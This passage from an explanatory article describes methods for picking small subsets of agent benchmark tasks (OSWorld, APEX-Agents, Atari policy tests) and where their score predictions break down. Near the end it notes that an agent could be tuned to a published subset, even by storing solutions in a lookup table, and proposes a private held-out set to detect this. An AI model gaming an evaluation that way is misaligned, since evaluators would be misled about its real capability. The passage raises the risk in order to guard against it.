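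They needed 50 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, 26 of 143 in CUA-World and 38 of 184 in MyPCBench, but 52 of 63 in the harder OSWorld2. GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.71 per task at the setting with its best OSWorld score, so using only the 50 OSWorld tasks cuts the cost of a run from roughly $209 to $36. Long tasks can save more in dollars. The same researchers put the cost of running GPT-5.4 on CUA-World's long tasks at about $4,000.

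With 50 OSWorld tasks chosen by the energy method, the average error in a left-out model's score was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for random subsets balanced by difficulty. But with 49 or 51 tasks, the energy method's error was over 4 points, so the 2.2 looks partly like luck, and an evaluator should expect an error closer to 4. In a separate comparison with 32 tasks, the energy method had a real but modest advantage, with an error of 4.4 points compared with 5.1 for balanced random selection.

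Guo and colleagues' method, DualViewEval, also uses information about how agents worked. It records six features of each attempt, including the number of steps, the share of tool calls that failed and whether the agent checked its changes. It then learns which tasks to keep and how to predict the full score from them. With 20 of the 480 APEX-Agents tasks, the average error was 3.8 points and τ was 0.78, so about 89% of pairs of agents were in the right order. A plain average over 20 random pass-or-fail tasks would be off by about 8 points at similar scores. If the 20 tasks cost as much as the average task, the $10,900 run would cost around $450.

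Most of this accuracy comes from past scores. Without the six features, the error on APEX-Agents was 4.1 points and τ was the same. The features helped more on SWE-bench Verified, where they raised τ from 0.72 to 0.85. These τ values are rough, since each test on APEX-Agents compared only about five agents.

### Choosing cases by how policies behave

Evaluators can also select tests to reveal weaknesses rather than to reproduce an average. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection. Each test case starts a policy partway through a simplified Atari game, and the policy fails if the game ends within ten steps.

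The method runs a group of separately trained policies, 15 in the main experiment, from each candidate situation:

1. It rejects the situation if every policy fails, since it may be impossible to survive.
2. Otherwise, the share of policies that fail is the situation's difficulty.
3. It places the situation on a grid according to how much the policies' games differ and how sure the policies are of their actions.
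4. In each cell of the grid, it keeps only the most difficult situation.

Betten and colleagues then ran 20 other policies on the selected cases. The policies failed 5 to 23 percentage points more often than on cases chosen because a single policy had failed them. The check for solvable cases also mattered, because in Space Invaders at least one other policy survived only 38% to 49% of the situations the single policy had failed.

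The grid prevents the set from filling up with near-copies. When Betten and colleagues took the 2,500 most difficult cases in Space Invaders without using the grid, the policies encountered about 2.3 different observations per case, compared with 31 with the grid. In Asterix, one policy accounted for 91% of passes on the 2,500 most difficult cases, so that set mainly measured how closely other policies resembled it. The grid did not help in Breakout, the simplest of the four games.

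Each extra policy takes the same amount of computing but brings a smaller gain. With 15 policies, the highest possible difficulty is 14/15, or 93%, and with 20 it is 95%. The method picks difficult cases on purpose, so the resulting failure rate doesn't estimate how often a policy fails in ordinary play. Betten and colleagues trained all the policies with the same algorithm, so the policies may share weaknesses.

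### When a new agent breaks the prediction

A subset that ranks existing agents correctly need not be diverse. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of worlds L and R, and three existing agents all choose their first lever at random. They differ only in whether they switch levers after one, two or three zeros.

| Agent | World L | World R | Full average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches after one zero | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
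| Switches after two zeros | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Switches after three zeros | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Always left (new) | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |

A method that uses only the average scores of the first three agents treats the two worlds as duplicates. It can drop every copy of R and still predict all three scores exactly. When "always left" is added as a fourth agent, the subset ranks it first, although it is the worst of the four on the full benchmark.

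Adding "always left" and "always right" to the agents used for selection would solve this problem, because their scores show that the worlds differ. Evaluators of language-model agents could similarly include an agent that does nothing and one that repeats stored actions. These agents need almost no computation, but they protect only against the kinds of hardwired behaviour the evaluator has thought of.

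The studies of real agents are more reassuring about moderate changes in the agents being tested. Terminal-Bench grew from 50 to 101 agents in three and a half months, with 17 new kinds of software, and Ndzomga's subsets still ranked the new agents almost perfectly. Guo and colleagues selected 40 tasks without using any of the seven Qwen models, then predicted those models' scores from the tasks with an average error of 2.0 points. However, the Qwen models scored between 13% and 32%, well within the range of the other models, so this tested the method on a new family but not on stronger agents.

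Scores are harder to predict for agents stronger than those already tested. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 language-model benchmarks. Taking a random sample and fitting a regression to predict the missing results outperformed most of the more elaborate methods. When the new models were stronger than those used to fit the predictions, few methods beat the plain average of a random sample. The researchers' own method for this situation did beat it consistently, but they call the gains modest and conclude that prediction fails at the frontier, where evaluators need it most.

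Aggarwal and colleagues show that a selection method can easily overfit the agents used to develop it. They let a coding agent improve the method for OSWorld2 using six models' results and hid a seventh model's results from it. Over 34 versions, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ndzomga also found that score predictions get worse when agents change, and the good results for rankings come from a period of gradual progress. But ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped between July and September 2026. A medium-difficulty filter set up for that test in July would probably have removed most of the levels that distinguished the September models.

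OSWorld's 50-task subset may already be near this point. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra, which was not among the nine models used to choose the subset, solved 42 of the 50 tasks in all five of its runs and never solved six others. At a higher setting it scored 91.6%, the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two models may still differ on the 245 tasks left out.

Developers can also tune an agent to a published subset, and this is easier when the subset is smaller. GPT-6 Astra needed about six batches of actions per OSWorld task, so if nothing in the tasks varied, a lookup table of around 300 rows could store solutions to all 50 tasks. This risk doesn't show up in past scores, because none of the earlier agents had seen the subset.

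Aitchison and colleagues reduce this risk by naming separate games for tuning, so that researchers can keep Atari-5 for the final test. They also found a second set of five games, none in Atari-5, that predicts the median with an error of about 14%. An evaluator could publish one set and keep the other private. If an agent's predicted median is much higher from the public set than from the private one, the agent may have been tuned to the public games, and a full run would be worth the money.
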